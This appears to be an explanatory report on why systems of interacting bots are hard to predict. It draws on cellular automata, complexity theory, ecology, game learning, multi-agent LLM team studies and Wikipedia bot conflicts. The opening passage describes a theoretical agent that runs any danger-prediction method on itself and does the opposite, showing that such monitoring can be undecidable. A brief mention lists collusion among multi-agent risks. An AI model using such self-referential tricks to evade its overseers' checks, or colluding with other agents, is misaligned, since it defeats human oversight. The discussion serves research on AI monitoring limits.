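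Because the Game of Life can imitate any program, no procedure can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. Franco and Gershenson extend the argument to language-model agents that can run programs. Given any method for predicting whether an agent will do something dangerous, they construct an agent that runs the method on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. They also describe an agent that runs one program and, if it ever finishes, starts a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do something dangerous requires determining whether the first program will finish, which is the halting problem.

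Only a proof can establish undecidability, because a thousand failed forecasts might just reflect a poor method. It also makes no sense to call a single event undecidable. The answer for any particular pattern may be easy to find, however many other patterns there are.

The proofs also assume unlimited memory or time. A system with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of joint states, so if it follows fixed rules, it must eventually repeat one. An observer who runs it until then knows its whole future. Franco and Gershenson find that predicting danger becomes decidable when an agent's memory and running time are limited, but can still take an impractical amount of computation.

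### Identical bots that share a signal

In *On the Predictability of Coupled Automata*, Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1991) found a clear division between systems of bots that are easy to predict and those that are hard to predict. Their model has any number of identical bots, each in one of a fixed set of modes. At every step, all the bots read the same on/off signal, which depends on how many bots are in each mode. Each bot then moves to a new mode that depends only on its current mode and the signal.

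The task is to find every bot's mode after *T* steps. Buss and colleagues call a system predictable if the work grows no faster than a power of the number of bots, the number of modes and the number of digits in *T*. By this standard, forecasting step 1,000,000,000 may take somewhat more work than forecasting step 1,000, but not a million times more, so simulating every step is too slow.

Whether a system is predictable depends on whether the rule for the signal specifies a particular mode, as in "on if exactly ten bots are in repair mode", or applies to any mode, as in "on if at least ten bots share a mode".

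If no mode is special, forecasting is easy because bots can only bunch together. Two bots in the same mode read the same signal and make the same move, so they never separate. The signal depends only on the sizes of the bunches, so it stays constant until two bunches merge. With 20 modes, there can be at most 19 mergers, and if 20 steps pass without one, every bot is in a fixed loop and no more mergers will happen. A forecaster therefore needs to simulate at most 400 steps and can then work out any later state from the loops. In an example where four bots start in four different modes, two share a mode after one step and three do after three steps, and from then on the system repeats every three steps.

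If the rule does single out a special mode, the bots can imitate a computer. Buss and colleagues arrange them so that each movable mode always holds one of two possible numbers of bots. A mode with the first number has a "token", and the signal is on only when the special mode has one. The positions of the other tokens record the contents of the computer's memory. While the signal is off, the tokens move around loops. When one reaches the special mode, the signal comes on and the imitated computer takes its next step. Anyone who could quickly forecast the bots could therefore quickly forecast the computer.

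This makes the forecasting problem *PSPACE-complete*. A fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if that takes an enormous amount of time. Computer scientists widely believe no such method exists, though the theorem doesn't prove it. *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks* (2015) proves the same result for networks whose members copy the majority of their neighbours, if they update in groups rather than all at once.

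The hard cases need both many bots and many modes. If each bot has only three modes, bots that start in the same mode stay together, so there are at most three groups. Three groups can occupy three modes in only 3³ = 27 ways, so the system must start repeating itself within 27 steps, however many bots it has.

Some rules mention a mode without really singling it out. For example, "On if every mode holds as many bots as repair mode" means only that all the modes hold equal numbers. Buss and colleagues prove that no procedure can always tell whether a rule really singles out a mode. The line between easy and hard systems is therefore exact, but there is no general method for telling which side a rule is on.

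They call the model "An Allegory about Chaos" in their subtitle and warn that it has no concrete consequences for the theory of chaotic physical systems. It also doesn't model Wikipedia, where bots differ and read different pages. But it shows that a system of identical, predictable bots can be easy or hard to forecast depending on one detail of what they all read.

### Emergence and surprise

*Emergence* usually means that a system has a pattern that arises from the bots' interaction and is not written in any single bot's rule. The room that hovers at 21 degrees with the cooler always on fits this broad definition. Bedau's *weak emergence* is narrower. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. These conditions include the starting state, anything that enters from outside, and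 the outcomes of random events.

Bedau's main example of weak emergence is the R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells in Life that grows in all directions and throws off gliders. It settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knew when he wrote, the only way to find this out was to run the pattern. The room isn't weakly emergent, since comparing the two thermostat settings is enough to predict what will happen.

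Weak emergence does not depend on what anyone knows or expects, so surprise is poor evidence of it. Someone who has watched the R pentomino settle a hundred times isn't surprised when it settles again, but the result is still weakly emergent. A bug in a single bot may astonish its owner even when the bot hasn't interacted with any others.

The definition is also hard to apply. Bedau admits that there is generally no proof that a property can be derived only by simulation, and that his claims about Life rest on experience. The definition covers many uninteresting properties too, such as the exact list of living cells at step 500 of a messy run. Bedau accepts this, but Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, also requires the large-scale behaviour to have a shorter description than the full details. This condition includes a travelling glider but excludes a screenful of noise.

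### From simple rules to unpredictable systems

These results suggest an argument that systems of bots are unpredictable even when each bot is simple.

1. Some very simple rules can carry out any computation.
2. Simple bots that interact can do so too, given enough of them.
3. No method can forecast every computation, and for many of them no known method is much faster than simulation.
4. Real systems of bots are like this.
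5. So nobody can forecast what real systems of bots will do.

Life and Rule 110 establish the first premise. The second has been proven for particular models. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021), for instance, uses Rule 110 to show that a network whose members follow simple threshold rules can imitate any computer. However, bots with a fixed amount of memory can carry out only computations that fit in that memory. The third premise is partly proven and partly a well-supported belief.

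The weakest step is the claim that real systems are like this. Wolfram Science, a website about Wolfram's work, supports it by suggesting that rules need very little complexity to be capable of any computation. But a system that can compute anything isn't necessarily doing so. Logic chips can be made into any computer, but they compute nothing until someone wires them together. Cook's starting rows and the token-carrying bots were carefully constructed, and nothing in the Wikipedia cases resembles them. The theorem is about the hardest cases, so it doesn't establish how hard the usual ones are.

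But ordinary cases can also be hard to predict. Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, sorted one-dimensional rules into four classes, depending on whether they settle down, repeat, look chaotic or produce complex structures. Toole and Page (2018), in *Predicting Cellular Automata*, tested how well someone who sees only part of the row could predict a cell's future state. They found that rules that settle down were very predictable, rules that repeat varied in predictability, and most chaotic and complex rules were unpredictable. So the objection that ordinary cases are easier is reasonable for rules that settle down or repeat, but we can't assume it holds for the rest.

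Even where nobody can forecast the details, averages and limits may be predictable. Bedau notes that most random patterns in Life soon produce a glider, and that someone could measure how often by running enough of them. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such regularities in the 256 simplest one-dimensional rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail, and checked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. They found such a rule in 240 of the 256 cases.

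Rule 146, for example, looks almost random. But if one groups its cells in threes and counts a block as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a 1 survives only between two other 1s. A solid run of ten such blocks therefore shrinks by two blocks every three steps of Rule 146 and disappears after 15. The same method is less useful for Rule 110, where one of the simplified versions shows only that the sequence 01010 never appears after the start.

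Averages may also be easier to predict from past behaviour than from the rules. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple models fitted to earlier runs of Life predicted its overall behaviour well, while a model built up from the rule for single cells failed. This suggests that Wikipedia's old edit histories might predict next year's number of reverts better than the bots' code would. Conversational agents may be similar. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that long conversations between language models drift towards habits typical of the models involved, whatever the topic, which makes the conversations partly predictable.

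Another problem with the argument is that a simulation can serve as a forecast. A prediction that is "no faster than running the system" takes at least as many steps, but it can take far fewer hours. Mathbot updated its lists daily, so its whole conflict with FrescoBot spans about 900 simulated days, which a computer could run through in seconds. Trading programs already act in milliseconds, so simulating them gives much less of a head start.

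### How the documented cases compare

Many of the surprising results in this report can be explained without a theorem. For each result, the table lists what someone would have needed to know to predict it, and what they could not have learned from the rules alone.

| Case | Enough to foresee the result | Not in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Heater and cooler | Both temperature settings | How cold the weather would be |
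| Book prices | Both sellers' multipliers | When a person would notice |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Both rules for writing links | When someone would complain |
| AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II | Both programs as written, including the bug | When the owner would step in |
| RussBot and Cydebot | Both rules and the outdated redirect | That an administrator would overlook the redirect |
| Xqbot and Darknessbot | The rule for fixing redirects | When people would rename an article |

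All six results were unforeseen by at least some of the people involved. None depended on random choices by the bots or showed sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Each was easy enough to compute that a person with the right information could have worked it out on paper. Anyone who had read both rules could have foreseen most of them.

The last column consists mostly of human decisions. In Bedau's terms, these are external conditions, so even a perfect simulation would need someone to supply them. A forecaster could have predicted that Darknessbot would undo Xqbot's edits if an editor restored an article's old title, but not that an editor would do so in September 2009.

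The flash crash is harder to classify. It was unforeseen, and it may have been sensitive to the timing of a few orders. But without knowing the programs' rules, nobody can test that or say how hard the crash would have been to compute.

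## Why complexity can grow faster than the number of bots

Most of the documented surprises involve only two bots, so there was only one pair of programs to compare. A third bot adds two more pairs, and a hundredth adds 99. This is the simplest argument that the difficulty of predicting a system of bots grows faster than the number of bots. Its strength depends on what one counts and on how many of the possible interactions happen.

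### Counting the possibilities

Suppose there are *n* bots, and each can be in any of *k* states, such as idle, reading or writing. Each bot can pair with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying by *n* counts every pair twice, once for each bot, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

Each of the *n* bots can be in or out of a group, so there are 2ⁿ possible groups, including the empty group and those with a single bot. If each bot has *k* possible states, which can occur in any combination with the others' states, the bots together have *k*ⁿ joint states. The number of states of the whole system is *k*ⁿ times the number of states of the wiki or market the bots share. If each bot acts once, any of the *n* can go first, any of the remaining *n* − 1 can go second, and so on, which gives *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 possible orders.

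| Quantity | 2 bots | 10 bots | 100 bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 1 | 45 | 4,950 |
| Groups, 2ⁿ | 4 | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Joint states with three states per bot, 3ⁿ | 9 | 59,049 | about 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Orders of action, *n*! | 2 | 3,628,800 | about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ |

A program could easily check all 4,950 pairs among 100 bots for incompatible rules. Checking every group, of any size, would take a computer about 40 billion years, even at a trillion groups a second.

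Checking bots in pairs can miss feedback loops that involve three or more. Suppose three shops sell the same kettle. Shop A sets its price at 1.1 times shop B's, B at 1.1 times C's, and C at 1.1 times A's. No two shops form a loop on their own, because in each pair only one shop sets its price based on the other's. All three together form a loop that multiplies prices by 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33, on each pass, so the prices keep rising.

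But most of the possibilities counted in the table may make no difference. If 100 bots edit 100 unrelated pages, the order in which they act doesn't change the result. And if the bots are interchangeable, it may be enough to know how many are in each state. There are only 5,151 ways to divide 100 bots among three states. The model by Buss and colleagues, in which a shared signal depends on how many bots are in each mode, partly works like this.

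The 319 bots that Tsvetkova and colleagues counted on the English Wikipedia make 50,721 possible pairs, but the study's figures imply that only 2 or 3% of these pairs ever reverted each other. This estimate is based on the reported *clustering*, the chance that two bots with a common revert partner have also reverted each other. For English it was 43%, 19 times as high as in a random network. In a random network, a common partner makes no difference, so the chance for any two bots is 43% divided by 19, or 2.3%. The true share may be a little higher, depending on how the researchers treated pairs with reverts in both directions.

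### Random links and stability

In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May worked out when a system becomes unstable as it gains parts. His mathematics suggested that adding species and connections can make an ecosystem less stable. Ecologists had generally assumed the opposite, because more species and connections gave energy alternative routes through the ecosystem. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited* (Thorne, 2026) reviews the long debate that followed May's result.

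His model starts with *S* parts at rest. If something disturbs one part on its own, it recovers at a fixed speed, which we can set to 1. The parts then influence one another through random links. The *connectance*, *C*, is the share of possible links that exist. A link is as likely to push the other part up as down, and σ measures how strong the links typically are. When *S* is large, the system is almost certainly stable if

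σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. "Stable" means that small disturbances die out.

The square root appears because random influences partly cancel. Each part receives about *SC* links, some pushing it up and others pushing it down, and the net push typically grows with the square root of the number of links. For example, 25 links with a strength of 0.2 typically produce a net push of 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is as strong as the part's own tendency to recover.

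The table shows two cases in which σ is 0.2, one where each part has links to a tenth of the others and one where each part always has links to five others.

| Parts | σ√(*SC*) when *C* stays at 0.1 | σ√(*SC*) with five links per part |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 6.32 | 0.45 |

If connectance (*C*) stays constant as the system grows, the system reaches its stability limit at 250 parts. If each part instead keeps five links, *C* falls as the number of parts (*S*) rises, so their product stays at five and the system remains stable at any size. The condition therefore limits the number and strength of each part's links, and size matters only if adding parts gives each part more links.

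The limit also depends heavily on the kind of link. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2011) compares random links with predator-prey links, which help one species and harm the other. With σ at 0.5 and *C* at 0.1, a random system exceeds its limit at 40 species, while a predator-prey system does so only at about 300. An increase in prey feeds more predators, which then reduce the prey and partly reverse the original increase.

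Bots can have both kinds of link. In the warehouse example, a surplus made the second bot send goods back, which reduced the surplus. The two booksellers each raised their price when the other did, so the increases reinforced each other. The review *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives a stability condition that covers both cases, σ√(*SC*)(1 + ρ) < 1, again with the recovery speed set to 1. The number ρ is negative if links within a pair tend to have opposite effects and positive if they tend to have the same effect. With σ at 0.2 and *C* at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 parts if ρ is −0.5, but only 111 if ρ is +0.5.

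Thorne splits the links between two parts into the average of what each does to the other and an exchange in which one part's gain matches the other's loss. In his simplest test, only the average can make the system unstable. In the extreme case where every link has an equal and opposite partner, the averages are all zero and the system is stable however many parts it has and however strong the links are.

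Other details also affect the limit. According to *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018), large systems are more likely to be stable if their parts respond at different speeds. The condition in *Stability of Ecological Systems* implies that a system is less likely to be stable if a few parts have far more links than the rest. That review treats May's result mainly as a reason to ask which structures keep real ecosystems stable, since many large ones evidently persist. Thorne reaches much the same view.

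The condition is also of limited use for bots because it describes only small disturbances near a resting state. It can predict that a disturbance will grow, but not where it will lead. Instability makes sensitive dependence possible but doesn't guarantee it. The two booksellers, for example, formed an unstable two-part system, yet their prices were easy to forecast. The formula would also be hard to apply to Wikipedia, because nobody has measured how strongly one bot's edits influence another's.

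### Programs that learn from one another

Programs that adjust their behaviour to one another may never stop adjusting. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied how this depends on the number of players. In their model, *p* players repeatedly choose actions, and each player has the same number of actions to choose from. Each player's payoff depends on what everyone does. The researchers drew the payoffs at random and kept them fixed.

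Each player keeps a score for every action. After each round, the old score shrinks by a fraction α, and the player adds what the action would have earned. If α is 0.1, a score of 10 followed by a payoff of 2 becomes 0.9 × 10 + 2 = 11. A player with a low α therefore has a long memory. Players choose higher-scoring actions more often, and the higher a second number, β, is, the more strongly they favor them. With β at 0.05, an action that is ahead by 10 points is about 1.65 times as likely as its rival.

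If α is large compared with β, everyone's choices settle into the same pattern wherever they start. If α is relatively small, the result depends on whether the players have shared interests. Players who tend to gain together still settle, but can reach any of several patterns depending on where they start. Competing players often never settle. Their choices may repeat in a cycle or vary chaotically, and an action can be popular for a long time and then almost disappear.

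When the players' payoffs are unrelated, learning settles on a single pattern only if α/β is greater than √(*e*(*p* − 1)), where *e* is about 2.718.

| Players | α/β needed to settle |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 4.95 |
| 100 | 16.40 |

With β at 0.05, two players have to forget roughly 8% of their scores every round, and ten players roughly 25%. For competing players, the range of settings at which learning fails to settle also grows with the number of players. Sanders and colleagues conclude that complex behaviour dominates completely when there are very many competing players.

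This is good evidence that more players can make learning less stable, and it supports the idea that large systems are more often unstable. But the range of unstable settings grows more slowly than the number of players. Going from 10 players to 100 makes the range only about 3.3 times as large.

The evidence for many players also comes almost entirely from mathematics. A game with ten players and ten actions each has a hundred billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues simulated only two to five players. They could allow each player 50 actions in two-player games, but only four in five-player games. The unstable range grew with the number of players, as predicted. With five players it was smaller than the theory implied, which isn't surprising because the theory assumes a very large number of actions. The researchers say most of the unsettled behaviour was chaos, based on Lyapunov exponents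 they calculated but did not publish.

Random payoffs may be a poor model of a real market, where one shop's price cut has a fairly predictable effect on another's sales. The model also allows every player to affect every other directly. It describes players that learn, so little of it applies to Wikipedia's spelling and redirect bots, which follow the same rule however often someone undoes their edits.

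Under a different learning rule, adding players can even make play more likely to settle. In *best-response* play, one player at a time switches to whichever action is best given what the others are doing. Play stops when nobody can gain by switching alone, a state called a pure Nash equilibrium. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) describes a proof that, if the players move in random order and the game has such an equilibrium, play is increasingly likely to reach one as the number of players grows. The same paper cites a result that in nearly all games with an equilibrium and more players than actions per player, play can reach every equilibrium from any starting point that is not itself an equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the order of moves can therefore decide where play stops, so an observer could be confident that the players will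 settle but unable to predict which equilibrium they will reach.

### Teams of language-model agents

Researchers who study AI agents commonly expect larger numbers of agents to bring new problems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect the deployment of many advanced agents to create systems of unprecedented complexity. They sort the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and list network effects and destabilising dynamics among the factors that could cause them. They don't establish how quickly the danger grows with the number of agents.

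*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team, all given the same tasks, tools and computing budget. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A *centralized* team has a coordinator that divides up the work and checks the results. In a *decentralized* team, all the agents discuss the task with one another, and a *hybrid* team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion.

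The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025 or earlier. The tasks included searching the web, analysing companies' finances, fixing software, and making objects in the game Minecraft. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. In the table, a turn is one step of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Tasks completed | Error factor |
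|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues summarise the number of turns for a team of *n* agents as 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724. By this formula, a team of six would need about 69 turns and a team of ten about 157, and doubling a large team multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3. Because the exponent is between 1 and 2, the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents but more slowly than the number of pairs of agents, which grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

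The exponent is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from teams of at most four agents. The researchers also fitted the formula to the averages for the different arrangements, so it mixes the effect of size with that of organisation. With three agents, independent teams took 11.4 turns and decentralized ones 26.1, so changing who talks to whom can more than double the number of turns without adding an agent. Extra turns also require more computation, but they don't necessarily make a system less predictable.

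The error factors need even more caution. They are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The factors of 17.2 for independent teams and about four for teams with a coordinator therefore don't mean that these teams made 17 and four times as many mistakes. Teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents.

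The agents in the independent teams exchanged no messages, so mistakes did not spread from one to another. Their mistakes went into the joint answer because nothing checked them. The comparison therefore supports the value of checking more than the idea that errors multiply as agents are added. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, neither the error factor nor the number of agents had a statistically significant effect of its own on performance.

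The task mattered much more. On financial analysis, centralized teams did 81% better than single agents, because different agents could study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time. On the Minecraft tasks, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, which then had to report to a third.

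The researchers also tested a wider range of team sizes, up to nine agents, with two of Google's models. One model did best with seven agents, while the other's decentralized team peaked with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in teams that build web applications. The amount of text processed per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose again, while the total kept rising throughout.

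These results make it hard to name a single rate at which teams become more complex. They also suggest that the effects of organisation are fairly predictable. Kim and colleagues picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases they had held back from their analysis, though they predicted success rates much less accurately.

### Thirteen editions of Wikipedia

Wikipedia's simple bots offer a rough test. If every pair of bots were equally likely to clash, total reverts would grow with the number of pairs, and the number of reverts each bot made would be roughly proportional to the number of other bots. The average bot on English Wikipedia would then have made about twice as many reverts as the average bot on Portuguese Wikipedia, and about three times as many as the average bot on Romanian Wikipedia.

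The table uses figures from Tsvetkova and colleagues for Wikipedia's first decade. The last column extends the earlier clustering-based estimate to all editions. It multiplies the share of pairs of bots with a revert between them by the number of other bots.

| Edition | Bots | Reverts of other bots, per bot | Same, per 1,000 bot edits | Estimated revert partners per bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 319 | 104.6 | 2 | 7 |
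| French | 225 | 59.3 | 4 | 9 |
| Spanish | 204 | 71.7 | 3 | 10 |
| Japanese | 182 | 100.4 | 6 | 12 |
| German | 178 | 24.1 | 4 | 7 |
| Portuguese | 164 | 185.0 | 6 | 13 |
| Chinese | 151 | 103.0 | 6 | 10 |
| Arabic | 132 | 161.7 | 11 | 11 |
| Hebrew | 124 | 83.9 | 6 | 10 |
| Czech | 122 | 59.0 | 5 | 8 |
| Hungarian | 116 | 66.8 | 4 | 9 |
| Persian | 106 | 63.8 | 5 | 7 |
| Romanian | 104 | 70.8 | 5 | 9 |

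The prediction fails badly. Bots on Portuguese Wikipedia reverted one another far more often than bots on English Wikipedia, although Portuguese Wikipedia had about half as many. The number of bots also can't explain the gap between Portuguese and German Wikipedia, which had similar numbers.

A *rank correlation* measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The rank correlation between the number of bots and reverts per bot is about 0.2. With only 13 editions, it would have to be above roughly 0.55 for us to easily rule out chance. The correlation between the number of bots and reverts per thousand edits is about −0.4, so editions with more bots had, if anything, fewer reverts relative to how much their bots edited.

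Some of the differences between editions have little to do with how many bots there were. Bots edited much more in some editions than in others. The same link bots made most of the reverts in every edition, and a change in one edition could cause reverts in another, so the 13 editions aren't independent. The data also cover up to 20 months more for some editions than for others. Each edition's bot count includes bots from a whole decade, some of which may never have been active at the same time.

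It is even less clear that the table measures conflict, since Geiger and Halfaker found that most reverts between bots were routine maintenance. The comparison does show that the number of bots in an edition would have been little help in estimating how often they reverted one another, though it can't prove that the number has no effect.

Tsvetkova and colleagues go further and suggest that conflict may be more likely where there are fewer bots. They base this on bots in smaller editions reverting each other more evenly, and note that bots are more active there. But interchangeable bots doing routine work also revert each other evenly, so evenness is weak evidence of more conflict.

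The change over time is somewhat more informative because it compares each edition with itself. Reverts kept increasing after the number of bots levelled off, so something else must have driven the increase, perhaps the growing number of articles and links that the bots maintained.

### Few links and separate modules

The estimates in the last column vary little with the size of the edition. English had three times as many bots as Romanian, but a typical bot in either had fewer than ten revert partners. This resembles the version of May's model in which each part keeps five links. Adding a bot that works on its own kind of page creates many possible pairs, but few of them interact. The estimates are rough, however, and two bots can influence each other without either reverting the other.

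Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, show that few links can also tame learning programs. They use essentially the same learning rule as Sanders and colleagues, but each player interacts only with its neighbours in a network. The *exploration rate*, which corresponds to α/β, measures how willing a player is to choose actions that have done less well. Learning is certain to settle if each player's exploration rate is greater than

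(the most that one neighbour can change the player's reward for an action) × (the number of neighbours).

Suppose one neighbour can change a player's reward by at most 0.5. In a ring, each player has two neighbours, so an exploration rate just above 1 is enough whether there are ten players or a million. If everyone interacts with everyone, ten players need a rate above 4.5 and a hundred need one above 49.5. The number of players matters in the second case only because it determines how many neighbours each player has.

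A high enough exploration rate guarantees that players settle, but such players choose almost at random, so the pattern they settle on may be far from the best they could do. The condition is not necessary, and players who explore less may settle too.

Hussain and colleagues also found an exception to the link between competition and chaos. If each pair of neighbours plays a game in which one's gain is exactly the other's loss, learning settles at any exploration rate above zero, regardless of the number of players. This resembles Thorne's stable case, in which every influence has an equal and opposite partner. Sanders and colleagues found chaos among three or more players whose payoffs sum to zero across the whole group, but in their games a player's reward depends on the whole combination of the others' actions, so the game doesn't split into contests between pairs.

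A designer can also divide a system into *modules*, groups whose members affect one another but not outsiders. Suppose 100 bots, each with three states, are split into 20 modules of five. Each module has 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so checking every module's states takes 4,860 checks instead of 5 × 10⁴⁷. The number of pairs of bots to compare falls from 4,950 to 200. The whole system still has as many joint states as before, but each module can be checked separately.

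May used earlier computer simulations to illustrate how modules affect stability. When 12 species had 15% of the possible links among them, the system was essentially never stable. When the same species formed three separate blocks of four, with 45% of the possible links inside each block, all three blocks were stable about 35% of the time. The average number of links per species was about the same in both cases.

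For all three blocks to be stable 35% of the time, each must be stable about 70% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.34. Ten such blocks would all be stable only about 3% of the time. Dividing a large system into blocks keeps an unstable block from disturbing the others, but it doesn't prevent instability from occurring somewhere.

That benefit disappears if something connects the modules. Wikipedia's language editions look like separate modules, with their own pages and rules, but the link bots carried the effects of a renamed article from one edition to all the others. During the flash crash, arbitrageurs linked the futures market to the stock market. Forbidding these connections would have meant losing the useful functions they served.

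### When large numbers help

Large numbers can also make a system more predictable, because independent deviations tend to cancel, as they did for the 10,000 bots that tossed coins. Suppose each bot averages 100 edits a day and typically deviates from this by 20, or 20%. If the bots vary independently, a hundred of them average 10,000 edits a day, and their total typically deviates by only 200, or 2%. With 10,000 bots, the typical deviation is 0.2%, a hundredth of the figure for one bot. The total is therefore easier to forecast in percentage terms, even though the system has far more possible joint states.

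This reasoning fails if the bots tend to deviate in the same direction. If *r* is the correlation between any two bots' daily edits, the typical deviation of the total is 20% × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*).

| Bots | Independent, *r* = 0 | Slightly correlated, *r* = 0.01 | Moving together, *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 2% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 20% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between bots, which would be almost impossible to notice in a single pair, makes the total of 10,000 bots ten times as variable as if the bots were independent. Adding more bots then hardly reduces the percentage deviation, which never falls below 2%.

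Shared code is one source of correlation. Many Wikipedia bots use the same toolkit, so a mistake in it could affect all of them at once. Agents that use the same language model may likewise make the same mistakes. A vote among them would then confirm a mistake instead of removing it.

Copying has a similar effect. If pricing programs follow one another, a mistake in one price appears in the others, and averaging the prices no longer removes it. Something similar can happen during long tasks, even when the agents start with different ideas. According to Kim and colleagues, voting improves results on tasks that need a single answer, such as writing a short program from a full description. On tasks with many steps, an early mistake changes what the agent encounters next, so later steps build on it. They cite earlier work in which agents' pictures of their surroundings overlapped by only 34%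 after ten interactions. By that point, the agents are no longer giving independent answers to the same question.

Bots can also act at the same time without sharing code or reading one another's output, if they respond to the same event. When an editor renamed an article, bots in many of Wikipedia's language editions changed their links to it. Programs set to sell when a price falls below some level may act independently on thousands of ordinary days, which makes their combined effect look small and steady. If the price then falls far enough to trigger all of them, they all sell at the same time, and records from the ordinary days predict poorly what happens next.

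## What happens when conversational agents talk to each other

Kim and colleagues tested agents that had tasks to finish. Conversational agents can also talk to each other without a task, and then their instructions don't determine where the conversation goes or when it ends. In a well-known early example from 1972, the reply rules were simple enough that a reader can partly reconstruct them from the transcript.

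### PARRY and DOCTOR

On 18 September 1972, someone at the University of California, Los Angeles, connected two programs over an early computer network. PARRY, which ran at Stanford, imitated a paranoid patient. DOCTOR, which ran on a computer at the research company BBN, imitated a psychotherapist. Cerf (1973) published the whole session in *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR*.

The session soon became a quarrel. PARRY's second line was "You should pay more attention", and PARRY later called DOCTOR repetitive and "a real nag". After 63 lines PARRY ended the session with a goodbye, and DOCTOR replied with a bill for $399.29.

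DOCTOR looked for certain words in PARRY's last line and turned part of that line into a reply. When PARRY wrote that it was about time "you showed some interest in my feelings", DOCTOR answered, "Oh? I showed some interest in your feelings?" It had copied everything after "about time" and swapped the pronouns. The same swap turned "if I trust you" into "Do you wish that you trust I?"

When DOCTOR found none of its keywords, it used one of five stock phrases, such as "Please go on". These phrases make up 27 of its 63 replies and repeat in a fixed order, with one exception. After seeing the cycle twice, a reader could have predicted most of the remaining stock phrases.

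The argument about repetition seems to have come from the word "same". PARRY complained three times about "the same" things or questions, and DOCTOR replied "In what way?", "What resemblance do you see?" and "What does that similarity suggest to you?" DOCTOR evidently had a rule that answered "same" with a question about likeness, whatever the sentence meant, so each complaint about repeated questions led to another question. PARRY was repetitive too, and told DOCTOR six times that it "went to the races".

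PARRY was designed to be hostile, so its quarrel with DOCTOR was only partly unplanned. But nothing in DOCTOR's rules was hostile, and a calmer partner would have received much the same questions without arguing.

PARRY and DOCTOR talked in 1972, but Tsvetkova and colleagues describe a 2011 conversation at Cornell University as the first between two chatbots. The chatbots, "Alan" and "Sruthi", were two copies of Cleverbot, a program that chooses its replies from lines people have typed to it. Their small talk quickly turned into an argument, partly about whether one of them was a robot. People often accuse chatbots of being robots, so Cleverbot's stored lines probably included many such accusations and denials. Two copies could produce an argument by reusing these lines, even though neither had a reason to start one.

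### When each reply becomes part of the next prompt

A language model replies by continuing a text (the *prompt*), which normally includes what both sides have written so far. Its reply can therefore depend on the whole conversation, whereas DOCTOR's depended mostly on the last line. As a result, a tendency too weak to notice in one reply can build up over many.

Suppose someone rates every message from 0 to 100 for how philosophical it is. Each reply's rating is 80% of the previous message's rating, plus 16 points for the model's mild tendency toward philosophy. The table shows three conversations that start at different ratings.

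| First message | After 1 reply | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 54 | 71 | 79 |
| 40 | 48 | 67 | 76 | 80 |
| 100 | 96 | 87 | 82 | 80 |

All three conversations end up near 80. The loop gain is 0.8, so the differences between them shrink, which is the opposite of sensitive dependence. If a person wrote every second message and always brought the rating back to 0, the model's messages would stay at 16. Someone who had only seen the model talk to people would have little reason to expect 80.

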